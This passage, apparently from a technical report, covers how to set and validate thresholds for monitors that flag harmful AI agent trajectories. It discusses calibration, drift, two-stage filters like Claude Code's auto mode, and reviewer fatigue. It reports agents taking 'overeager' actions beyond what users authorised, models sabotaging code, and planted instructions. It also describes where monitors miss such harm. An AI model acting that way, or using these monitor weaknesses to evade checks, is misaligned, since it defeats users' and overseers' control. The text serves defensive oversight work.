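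This 1% cap applies to steps. Because one flagged step is enough to bring a trajectory to an auditor, the FPR per trajectory can be far higher than 1%, and recall would be higher too. The cap can therefore be compared with Pramod and colleagues' 10% only if both are measured on whole trajectories.

Some monitors had no usable threshold at a 1% cap because of how the researchers treated refusals. For about 5% of harmless steps, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to give a score or its provider blocked the request, and the researchers gave these steps the highest suspicion score. Any threshold that flagged anything therefore flagged at least 5% of harmless steps. The lemma implies that refusals should instead be ranked by their likelihood ratio. If a monitor refused 5% of harmless steps and 20% of harmful ones, a refusal would have a ratio of 4 and should rank well below an actual high score. Ranking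 refusals this way would let the operator use the monitor's other scores at a 1% cap.

### Averaging over a range of caps

Researchers who don't know how many audits an operator can afford can average recall over a range of FPRs. The partial area under the ROC curve does this:

partial area = (1/m) × area under the curve from an FPR of 0 to an FPR of m.

Dividing by m gives the average recall over all FPRs up to m. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets m at 20%. At that cap, a perfect monitor scores 1 and one that flags at random scores 0.1. The running example's monitor scores 0.92, compared with a full AUC of 0.983.

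They reject the full AUC because auditors could not cope with the false alarms at high FPRs. They also considered plotting the FPR on a logarithmic scale, which gives more weight to very low rates, but the resulting metric was noisy on small samples and depended heavily on where the scale started. They describe the 20% limit as pragmatic, meant mainly to leave out the part of the curve that nobody would use.

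The study tested whether monitors tuned on invented examples would work on more realistic ones. The researchers generated 2,000 trajectories with language models and used them to choose among 15 prompts and three monitoring models. They then tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 trajectories in which agents ran real code in isolated environments. Half were harmless, and in the other half an automatic check confirmed that the agent had completed a harmful side task. The monitors chosen on the two sets of invented examples had partial areas of 0.853 and 0.866. More elaborate prompt tuning improved the results little further and sometimes made them worse.

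These scores may somewhat overstate how well the monitors perform. The researchers left out the roughly 49% of runs in which the agent had a harmful side task but didn't complete it, because they couldn't tell a failed attempt from no attempt. An operator would also want to catch failed attempts, but the test doesn't measure how many of them the monitors would flag.

The partial area also guided the choice of score format. In a preliminary test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a single yes-or-no verdict gave a partial area of 0.27, the average of five verdicts gave 0.50, and one score from 1 to 10 gave 0.91. A yes-or-no monitor has only one operating point, and its FPR may be far from the FPRs that matter. Asking for a score costs no more than asking for a verdict, so operators have little reason to use verdicts instead.

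Averaging makes the result less sensitive to the scores of a few trajectories. With 3,750 harmless test trajectories, recall at an FPR of 0.5% depends on the scores of the top 19, whereas the partial area uses the top 750. But a 20% limit is 40 times what the auditors in the running example can handle, so almost all of the average comes from thresholds they couldn't use.

Ranking monitors by partial area can put them in the wrong order. A second monitor might give very high scores to 80% of harmful trajectories but score the other 20% no differently from harmless ones. Its partial area is 0.82, well below the first monitor's 0.92, but at an FPR of 0.5% it catches 8 harmful trajectories a day and the first catches 6.6. An operator with 500 audits should choose the second monitor, and needs the ROC curve, or at least recall at an FPR of 0.5%, to see why.

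## Setting the cutoff on real data

The thresholds so far come from bell curves whose shape is known exactly. An operator has only a calibration set, a sample of labelled items set aside for choosing the threshold. The obvious way to cap the FPR is to score the harmless items in this set and take the lowest threshold that flags no more than the allowed share of them.

That threshold gives a true FPR above the cap about half the time. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets, each with 1,000 items, of which half were harmless on average, and set a threshold on each for a cap of 5%. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error rate over several parts of the data, did no better. By chance, a sample can contain too few high-scoring harmless items, which makes the threshold too low, and this is about as likely as containing too many,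 which makes it too high.

The odds are slightly worse with a tight cap. If the operator in the running example scores 1,000 harmless trajectories and sets the threshold so that five exceed it, there is a 62% chance that the true FPR is above 0.5%. There is a 90% chance that it lies between 0.26% and 1.05%, or 260 to 1,050 false flags a day. The error doesn't average out over time, because the operator uses the same threshold every day.

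A small correction fixes the average. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a rule that amounts to

(flagged calibration items + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ cap,

where n is the number of harmless items. With 1,000 items and a cap of 0.5%, this allows four flags instead of five. Averaged over many possible calibration sets, the true FPR is then just under 0.5%. But an operator has only one calibration set, and the chance that its threshold breaks the cap is still 44%. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, make the same objection to controlling only the average.

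### The umbrella algorithm

Tong and colleagues instead limit the probability of exceeding the cap. They call their method an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score. The operator chooses the cap α and a tolerance δ, the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and then follows five steps.

1. Set aside n harmless items that played no part in training or tuning the monitor.
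2. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank k, calculate the chance that a threshold at the k-th score would break the cap: v(k) = Σ C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n. Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n.
4. Take the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ.
5. Flag every new item that scores above the k-th score.

The formula comes from counting how many calibration scores fall below the true cutoff, which is the score that exactly a fraction α of all harmless items exceed. A threshold set at the k-th lowest of the n calibration scores breaks the cap only if it is below the true cutoff, which means that at least k calibration scores are below that cutoff. Each score is below it with probability 1 − α, so the chance of at least k is a sum of binomial probabilities, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

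With 1,000 harmless trajectories, a cap of 0.5% and a tolerance of 5%, v(998) is 12.4% and v(999) is 4.0%. The algorithm therefore sets the threshold at the second-highest score, which leaves one calibration item above it. In Tong and colleagues' simulations, at least 95% of the thresholds chosen by the algorithm kept the true FPR within the cap.

Liu and colleagues classified molecules, some of them toxic or carcinogenic, and wanted to cap the rate of one kind of error. When they skipped this step, using neural networks without the umbrella algorithm, the error rate exceeded the cap in 70–90% of repeated runs, even when overall accuracy was high.

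The guarantee lowers recall, but by less as the calibration set grows. The table shows the algorithm's results on the running example with a cap of 0.5% and a tolerance of 5%. The last two columns give the median outcome.

| Harmless items | Items allowed above the threshold | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 598 | 0 | 0.12% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.17% | 53% |
| 10,000 | 38 | 0.39% | 63% |
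| 100,000 | 463 | 0.46% | 65% |

If the operator knew the score distributions, recall would be 66%. One day's traffic is enough to set a cutoff that comes within about one percentage point of that recall, if the operator can treat the traffic as harmless.

Schirmer and colleagues compared the two kinds of guarantee on solutions to maths problems and on conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. They counted a false alarm whenever any step of a safe sequence crossed the threshold, so their limit applied to whole sequences. Both methods kept false alarms within the limit, and on the maths problems the method that controls only the average false alarm rate caught more errors. That method seems a reasonable choice when exceeding the limit means a little overtime. An operator whose monitor blocks users' work automatically has more reason to choose the stronger guarantee, even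 if it catches fewer errors.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The most cautious threshold the algorithm can choose is the highest score in the calibration set. Its chance of breaking the cap is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the operator needs

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

For 95% confidence, a cap of 2% requires at least 149 harmless items, 1% requires 299, 0.5% requires 598, and 0.1% requires 2,995. With exactly the minimum number of items, one odd trajectory determines the threshold.

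Published tests of monitors often use fewer harmless examples. In *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors*, Debsarkar and Nahata set a threshold at a 2% FPR for a monitor for sabotaged code, and they note that it depends on the two highest-scoring of 99 human-written programs. If two of 99 harmless programs reach the threshold, the true FPR could plausibly be from 0.4% to 4.7%. Even a threshold above all 99 would have had a 14% chance of a true FPR over 2%.

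Their conclusions also depend on the threshold. The monitor caught a larger share of older models' sabotage than of Claude Sonnet 5's, and the gap was 19 percentage points at an FPR of 1%, 17 at 2% and 8 at 5%. When they set the 2% threshold on honest programs written by Sonnet 5 instead of by people, the share caught rose from 78% to 83% for the older models and from 61% to 74% for Sonnet 5.

Many evaluators choose the threshold on the same items they use to report results, so the problem doesn't show up in those results. Pramod and colleagues did this for their main results, but they also tried setting thresholds on a separate tenth of the harmless trajectories, which gave them about 58 for the split-up requests. That is enough for their 10% cap, which needs 29 trajectories, but not for a 2% cap. When they used the separate tenth, the share of timely flags on those requests fell by about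 12 percentage points on average with one of their monitoring models.

General-purpose statistical bounds need far more data than the binomial formula at such low rates. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) suggests one that adds a margin of √(log(2/δ) / 2n) to the FPR measured on the calibration set. With 1,000 items (n) and a tolerance of 5% (δ), the margin is 4.3 percentage points, which is too large to support a cap of 0.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million items. The binomial formula is much tighter because it accounts for rare events varying less.

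### Tied scores

Language-model monitors often give whole-number scores, and many harmless items get the same score. The umbrella algorithm's guarantee still holds when scores tie, as long as the monitor flags only items that score strictly above the cutoff. This can leave part of the allowance unused. Flagging a random share of the items tied at the cutoff can use up the remainder, as in the four-score example.

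A monitor that gives its top score to more harmless items than the cap allows has no usable threshold. Pramod and colleagues call the share of harmless items with the top score the saturation floor. On planted instructions, it was 63% for the content-judging monitor described earlier and 86% for a similar one. Auditing a random sample of the top-scoring trajectories doesn't solve this, because to reduce a floor of 63% to an FPR of 0.5%, the operator could audit only 1 in 126 of them and would catch at most 0.8% of the harmful trajectories.

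Another of their monitors used one model call to read the untrusted content and a second to give the verdict. It gave the top score to about a quarter of harmless trajectories, and the researchers traced most of this to the first call's summary, which biased the second toward a verdict of suspicious. Changing the prompt or the design may therefore lower the minimum false alarm rate.

Averaging several scores is a simpler remedy. Five scores from 1 to 10 can have 46 different averages, which gives the operator many more thresholds to choose from. Averaging doesn't help if the model answers 10 every time. An operator can check for this before deployment by counting how many harmless calibration items get the top score.

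### When traffic changes

The umbrella algorithm assumes that calibration items and future harmless items come independently from the same distribution. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation, and in deployment, violations of this assumption probably cause more trouble than small samples do.

Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds for their Gemini probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmless coding requests padded with whole code repositories, prompts that averaged over 900,000 tokens. One probe had an FPR of 1.1% on short traffic and 82% on the long prompts. Its score depends on the highest token values, so a longer prompt, like a longer trajectory, is more likely to score high by chance. If 1% of the running example's traffic consisted of such prompts, they alone would produce 820 false flags a day.

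Probes that averaged over tokens failed in the opposite way. Two of them kept their FPR on long prompts at or below 0.5% but missed 88% and 99% of attacks there, because a short harmful passage barely changes the average. An operator watching only the number of flags would have noticed the earlier failure but not this one. Training the first of these two probes on long prompts cut its miss rate there from 88% to 1.3% and raised its FPR from zero to 1.2%, at 22 times the training cost. Some other designs did nearly as well after training only on short prompts.

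The source of the calibration prompts matters even when their length is similar. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They set thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 harmless prompts from a curated collection. On prompts from real users, one detector's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four language models it protected. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. The detector's rates were lower when it was calibrated on equally small samples of real prompts, so the curated prompts were the main problem.

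Setting the threshold on real traffic brought that detector's FPR back to between 3.2% and 5.4%. Its average recall on one of the models then fell from 97% to 57%, because the 97% had depended on a much higher FPR than the researchers had aimed for. For one type of attack on the same model, recall was 11% at an FPR of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. Many attack scores can be just below the threshold, so a small calibration error can change recall by a large amount.

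A threshold that raises no false alarms on the calibration set can also give false confidence. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested a classifier that flags an agent's reply if it closely resembles the records the agent has retrieved, since the resemblance may mean the agent is passing on a planted instruction. He set a separate threshold for each of two agent models, using 192 legitimate replies from each, and neither threshold flagged any of them. On 192 replies to new request templates, the classifier flagged 15 from one agent and 69 from the other. For the first agent, it caught only 1 of 19 harmful replies at the calibrated threshold, compared with 11 at the default.

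If the 192 replies had been independent samples of future traffic, zero flags would have ruled out an FPR above 1.5% with 95% confidence. The actual rates were 8% and 36%. One reason is that the replies came from only 24 templates. If the template determines whether a reply triggers the classifier, the operator has only 24 independent observations, which rule out only an FPR above about 12%. Similarly, a thousand trajectories from ten customers give much less information than a thousand from different customers. The calibration set should cover many customers, tasks and days, and the operator should test the threshold on customers who were not in it.

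After deployment, the daily number of flags gives an early warning of changes in the FPR, because nearly all flags are false. If harmless scores in the running example rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, the count would go from about 507 to 670, while chance alone varies it by about 22. A rise of half a standard deviation would produce 1,900 flags. The count is almost useless for tracking harmful trajectories, because there are too few of them to affect it.

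### Harmful items among the harmless ones

The easiest way to keep a calibration set current is to use recent traffic and assume it is harmless. This is safe at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, because the few harmful trajectories raise the threshold only very slightly.

With more contamination, the threshold ends up much too high. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, give an example with two bell curves two standard deviations apart, where 15% of the items labelled as the first group belong to the second. A cap of 5% then gives a threshold of 2.52 instead of 1.64. The true error rate is 0.6%, but the classifier detects only 30% of the second group instead of 64%. The running example is more sensitive because its cap is tighter. If 1% of the supposedly harmless items were harmful, the threshold would rise from 2.58 to 3.18 and recall would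 fall from 66% to 43%.

Yao and colleagues correct for this by estimating how much the mislabelled items inflate the measured error rate and subtracting that amount. Their method needs a figure for the amount of mislabelling, and if that figure is too high, the true error rate could exceed the cap. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, estimate the mislabelling from the data, but they have to assume a particular form for the likelihood ratio. They also assume that all items of one class are equally likely to be mislabelled, which is doubtful here because people probably mislabel subtle harm more often than obvious harm.

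If auditors are available, it is simpler to have them check the 100 highest-scoring items in a calibration set of 10,000 and remove the harmful ones. This is enough because only the highest scores affect the threshold.

### A fixed threshold or each day's top 500

Auditing the 500 highest-scoring trajectories each day requires no calibration, because that day's scores determine the threshold. The next table compares this with a fixed threshold of 2.58, assuming that auditors examine flagged trajectories in order of arrival and stop at 500 per day.

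| Day | Flags at 2.58 | Harmful trajectories audited, fixed threshold | Harmful trajectories audited, top 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 507 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Harmless scores 0.5 higher | 1,900 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Harmless scores 0.5 lower | 112 | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Half the usual traffic | 253 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 harmful trajectories | 1,159 | 290 | 430 |

On every day, auditing the top 500 scores does at least as well as using a fixed threshold. Most of the difference on busy days comes from the order of the audits, so an operator with a fixed threshold could get the same gain by auditing the highest scores first. On quiet days, the advantage comes from using audits that would otherwise go unused. Those extra audits are worthwhile only if a miss costs enough, and $5,000 is not enough.

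A fixed threshold has two advantages that the table doesn't show. Auditors don't have to wait for all the day's scores, and the operator can see from a jump in flags, such as from 507 to 1,159, that something has happened. A top-500 list always has 500 entries, so an operator who uses one should also track how many trajectories exceed a fixed score.

The two methods combine well. With a threshold of 3.09, the monitor in the running example flags about 105 trajectories a day for immediate audit, including 4.6 of the 10 harmful ones. The other 395 audits can go to the highest-scoring remaining trajectories at the end of the day, and the total number of harmful trajectories caught is still 6.6. Alternatively, the operator can set each day's threshold at the previous day's 500th-highest score. This gives immediate flags and adjusts to gradual changes in traffic, but it adjusts a day late when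 traffic changes suddenly.

### What random audits can measure

None of these methods limits the number of misses. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* states that controlling false positives does not by itself bound the share of harmful items that get through. Audits of flagged trajectories can't reveal misses either, so the operator has to look for them by auditing trajectories that the monitor did not flag.

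Random audits may also discourage misbehaviour, but they are a weak way to measure harm when it is rare. Suppose auditors examine n random unflagged trajectories and find nothing harmful. If a share r of unflagged trajectories were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on r of roughly 3/n. This assumes that auditors recognise harm whenever they see it.

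Auditing 1,500 unflagged trajectories takes the running example's whole staff three days. If the sample is clean, meaning that none of them is harmful, it rules out only harm rates above 0.2%. A rate of 0.2% would still mean about 200 missed harmful trajectories a day. Auditors find 6.6 a day among the flags, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 3%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean audits, which would occupy the whole staff for 60 days. The true rate among unflagged trajectories in the example is about 1 in 30,000, so a sample of 30,000 would contain no harmful trajectory about a third of the time.

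An audit of a trajectory just below the threshold, with a score between 1.58 and 2.58, is about 15 times as likely to find harm as an audit of a random unflagged trajectory. That range contains about 2.6 of the 3.4 harmful trajectories that the monitor misses each day, along with some 5,250 harmless ones. An operator who concentrates audits there can still estimate the total number of misses by weighting each harmful trajectory found by the inverse of its chance of selection. But harm of a kind that the monitor doesn't recognise at all may get very low scores, and only audits spread over all the traffic can find it.

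If the operator set aside 50 of the 500 daily audits for random checks, recall would fall only from 66% to about 65%, and the random sample would reach 1,500 in a month. That sample would be large enough to detect a monitor that misses hundreds of harmful trajectories a day, but far too small to tell whether it misses three or thirty.

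## Allowing for second stages and tired reviewers

The running example has so far counted a harmful trajectory as caught once the monitor flags it. In practice, an auditor also has to recognise the harm. The audit catch rate is the share of harmful flagged trajectories that auditors recognise, so

share of harm caught = recall × audit catch rate.

If auditors caught 80% of the harm they read at every threshold, the total caught would fall by a fifth at each one, and the best threshold would stay the same. But a lower threshold gives auditors more to read and makes harm rarer in what they read, and both may lower their catch rate. Auditors might then catch less harm at the threshold that fills the audit budget than at a higher one.

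Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this problem for cockpits, power plants and automated factories, where an alarm alerts an operator who then checks the data. They modelled the alarm and the operator as two noisy detectors with partly correlated errors, and showed that designers could gain a lot by adjusting the alarm's threshold to the operator's workload. Designers usually chose the threshold that gave the best balance of detections and false alarms for the alarm alone, which is not the best threshold for the alarm and operator together.

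How much an auditor's judgement can add depends on the correlation between its errors and the monitor's. Suppose that correlation is r, and each separates harmful from harmless trajectories by three standard deviations. Combining them optimally gives a separation of 3 × √(2/(1 + r)). That is 4.2 if the errors are independent, 3.5 if r is 0.5, and still 3 if the auditor and the monitor always make the same mistakes.

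Too many false alarms can also make operators respond slowly or ignore alarms altogether, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite Sorkin and Woods's finding that an operator with an alarm may outperform an operator alone only when false alarms are fairly rare. Their own results partly conflict with this. Student pilots did a steering task while watching for air-traffic conflicts, with an alert that was wrong about a quarter of the time. When the alert gave four false alarms per miss instead of one, the pilots complied with it less, but their accuracy and steering improved. However, over half of the events were real conflicts, and even at the lower threshold only 28% of alerts were false, compared with nearly 99% of flags in the running example.

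### A fast filter and a slower check

The second stage can also be a model. In Claude Code's auto mode, a fast filter decides whether to block an action before it runs, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, the model processes the same input again and reasons before making a decision.

Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 of its employees' real tool calls, and misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter had an FPR of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of overeager actions, while the full pipeline had an FPR of 0.4% and missed 17%. Dividing the pipeline's rates by the filter's gives the middle row of the table.

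| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions blocked | Likelihood ratio of a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter | 8.5% | 93% | 11 |
| Reasoning check, on actions the filter flagged | 4.7% | 89% | 19 |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 83% | 208 |

The reasoning check removes 95% of the false flags and 11% of the true ones. The likelihood ratios of the two stages multiply, so a block by the full pipeline is much stronger evidence than a block by either stage alone.

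An FPR of 8.5% would be too high if the filter worked alone. It is acceptable here because a false flag only uses some extra compute, whereas an overeager action that the filter misses never reaches the reasoning check, so the pipeline's recall can't exceed the filter's.

Suppose the company in the running example put a reasoning check with the same two percentages between its monitor and its auditors. If it kept the threshold at 2.58, only about 29 of the 507 daily flags would reach the auditors. Recall would fall from 66% to 59%, and the auditors would have little to do. Lowering the threshold to 1.26 would raise recall to 85%. The monitor would then send about 10,450 trajectories a day to the check, which would pass 500 on to the auditors. This assumes that the check works equally well on trajectories with high and low monitor scores, which the operator would have to test.

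McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for using low-compute probes as filters in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes look for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences. At an FPR of 1%, the best probe found 43% of these conversations, and the best language-model monitor found 55% while using far more computation. The researchers considered both too weak for flags that affect users directly, but they suggest that a probe could run at an FPR of 20% to 40% if a flag only triggers further analysis.

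Their two-stage system sends the language model the conversations whose probe scores are closest to the median, then averages the two scores. This did better than either method alone with the same amount of compute. But half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median was close to the boundary between high-stakes conversations and the rest. When 1 trajectory in 10,000 is harmful, a trajectory with a median score is almost certainly harmless, so the operator should send the highest-scoring trajectories to the second stage instead.

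### How well 52 cases measure a miss rate

Auto mode's 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. The two rates differ by only about five actions, so the reasoning check could plausibly discard anywhere from 4% to 22% of true flags. Anthropic also tuned the filter on these 52 actions, so its recall on new ones may be somewhat lower.

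The miss rate also depends on the kind of harm. The pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. In a later test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic reports that the miss rate in that test fell from 12% to 7% after it strengthened the classifier.

Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project folder without sending them to the classifier. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate much higher than 17%, particularly because of these unchecked edits.

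A different threshold might not prevent many of the misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

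### People who approve prompts

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked users to approve most risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of the two methods. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

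| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only 6, so the errors were correlated, as in Sorkin and Woods's model.

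The order of the stages matters too. If the testers had reviewed only the commands that auto mode blocked, had the final say, and paid no more attention than before, they would have stopped 137 commands, or 13%. People would presumably look harder at a command they knew a classifier had flagged, but the study didn't test this.

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the drop, but another is that testers who click through prompts quickly may be more likely to reach 50.

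The 13.6% is a poor estimate of an audit catch rate. A vendor ran the study on a product it sells, and tested people approving prompts during other work, not trained auditors. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. In a blog post, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but points out that it would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

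Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. Users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most prompts are harmless, and users may reject a plan because it is unsuitable rather than dangerous. Still, the difference suggests that people examine some requests much more closely than others.

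*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a smaller change among 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews in which they asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Approval rates alone can't show whether the reviewers became less careful or the code improved.

### Harm that auditors rarely see

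Auditors may also miss harm because they seldom encounter it. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search images somewhat like airport baggage scans. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people set a higher threshold of evidence for reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. The average shift was large, though signs of publication bias suggest the true effect is smaller. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ.

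How rare targets are for an auditor depends on the monitor's precision, which is 1.3% at a threshold of 2.58 and 3.9% at 3.04. Most of the rare-target conditions in the meta-analysis had targets in 2% to 5% of images, so their target rates are close to those in the running example, although searching an image is very different from reading a trajectory.

Radiologists have shown a similar effect in their routine work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months. About 1% of the cases the radiologists read had cancer, and they missed 30% of the inserted cancers. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, they missed 12% of the cancers. The radiologists knew that the later session was an experiment, so the two settings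 differed in more than prevalence.

Reviewers may miss a rare kind of harm even if harm in general is common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

### Studies that found little or no effect

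Some of these misses are mistakes in entering an answer. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for tools among other objects and let half of them correct their previous answer.

| Images with a target | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Prevalence had no statistically significant effect on the people who could correct themselves, but with only ten people in that group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Slips like these are less likely in a ten-minute audit than in a search that takes under three seconds.

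Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues, which found that prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Mallett, Fanshawe and colleagues, in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, describe eye-tracking studies of chest X-rays with the same result, although readers spent longer on each image when they expected more disease. In two such studies by Reed and colleagues, according to *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, radiologists spent 8 to 10 seconds on a normal image when they expected disease in 30% of cases, and 17 to 18 seconds when they expected it in 73%. Even 30% is far above the 1.3% in the auditors' queue, so these studies don't show what happens when harm is very rare.

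The best evidence against a fatigue effect comes from breast screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, examined decisions by 360 experts on mammograms from over a million women. Cancer detection did not decline over runs of up to 200 consecutive cases. The experts went from calling back 4.7% of women for more tests to 3.2%, mostly because they raised fewer false alarms, and their average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. They set their own pace and breaks. A Norwegian study that the researchers discuss found a small decline, with about 5% fewer cancers detected by the hundredth case.

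Trained auditors who can take breaks are probably more like these experts than like people who click through prompts while coding. An operator should therefore measure whether the catch rate collapses as auditors do more audits, rather than assume it will.

### The best threshold for a tired team

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less reliable with each request. In this model, sending more actions for review can make a system less safe, and the safest escalation rate is below 100%. These results come from applying a model of fatigue to scored data rather than from a study of people.

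The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose the 14 auditors recognise 90% of harmful trajectories when they have almost nothing to do, and the rate falls as the number of flags grows:

audit catch rate = 0.9 × exp(−flags/500).

| Flags per day | Threshold | Recall | Audit catch rate | Harm caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.31 | 38% | 81% | 31% |
| 125 | 3.04 | 49% | 70% | 34% |
| 250 | 2.81 | 57% | 55% | 31% |
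| 500 | 2.58 | 66% | 33% | 22% |

The best choice is about 125 flags a day, which catches 34% of harm. Using all 500 audits catches only 22%, even though the monitor then flags more harmful trajectories.

Under this formula, each additional flag lowers the catch rate by 0.2% of its current value, so it is worth adding only if it raises the expected number of harmful trajectories flagged by more than 0.2%. At 125 flags a day, the monitor flags an expected 4.9 harmful trajectories, and the next trajectory has a 1% chance of being harmful. Flagging it would add 0.01 to 4.9, or about 0.2%, so the gain and the loss are equal. At 500 flags, flagging the next trajectory would add only 0.04%.

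The company still needs all 14 auditors when it sends them 125 flags a day. Each auditor does about nine audits a day and has 40 minutes for each. If the company dismissed most of the team, the remaining auditors would be as busy as before. If it doubled the team, and fatigue depended on the number of audits per person, it would do best to send about 230 flags a day, and the auditors would catch 40% of harm.

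The formula is only illustrative, and it is pessimistic. At 500 flags, each auditor does about 36 audits, and the formula puts the average catch rate for the day at 37% of its starting value. If the testers' catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over 50 prompts, their average over the first 36 would be about three quarters of its starting value. The breast-screening experts showed no decline.

With slower fatigue, the advantage of a higher threshold almost disappears. If the 500 in the formula were 2,000, about 400 flags would catch the most harm, 47%, but using all 500 audits would catch nearly as much. In general, if the catch rate declines exponentially, using the full audit budget catches the most harm as long as a full workload lowers the catch rate by less than about 17% of its starting value.

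An automatic second stage helps a tired team more than a higher threshold does. With the reasoning check described above and the original fatigue formula, the best monitor threshold is about 2.18. At that threshold, the monitor sends about 1,450 trajectories a day to the check, which passes about 75 to the auditors. About 9% of those are harmful, so harm is also less rare in the queue, and the auditors catch 55% of all harm.

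The catch rate also changes the expected-cost rule. An audit prevents a loss only if the auditor recognises the harm, so a constant catch rate a raises the cutoff from c / L to c / (a × L). If an audit costs $50, a miss costs $5,000 and auditors recognise 70% of harmful trajectories, the monitor should flag trajectories whose chance of being harmful is at least 1.4%, instead of 1%.

### Measuring and raising the catch rate

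An operator who doesn't measure the catch rate will also underestimate prevalence. With 500 audits and a catch rate of 33%, auditors would confirm about 2.2 harmful trajectories a day out of the 6.6 that the monitor flags. If the operator counted only the confirmed cases, the prevalence estimate would be a third of what it should be. When the audit budget is slack, the expected-cost rule would then set the threshold about 0.37 too high.

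The operator can measure the catch rate by adding known harmful trajectories to the queue without telling the auditors which they are. Ten a day would use 2% of the audit budget and provide 200 test cases in 20 days. If auditors recognised 70% of them, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. To see the effect of workload, the operator would have to compare the rates on busy and quiet days, or early and late in a shift. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

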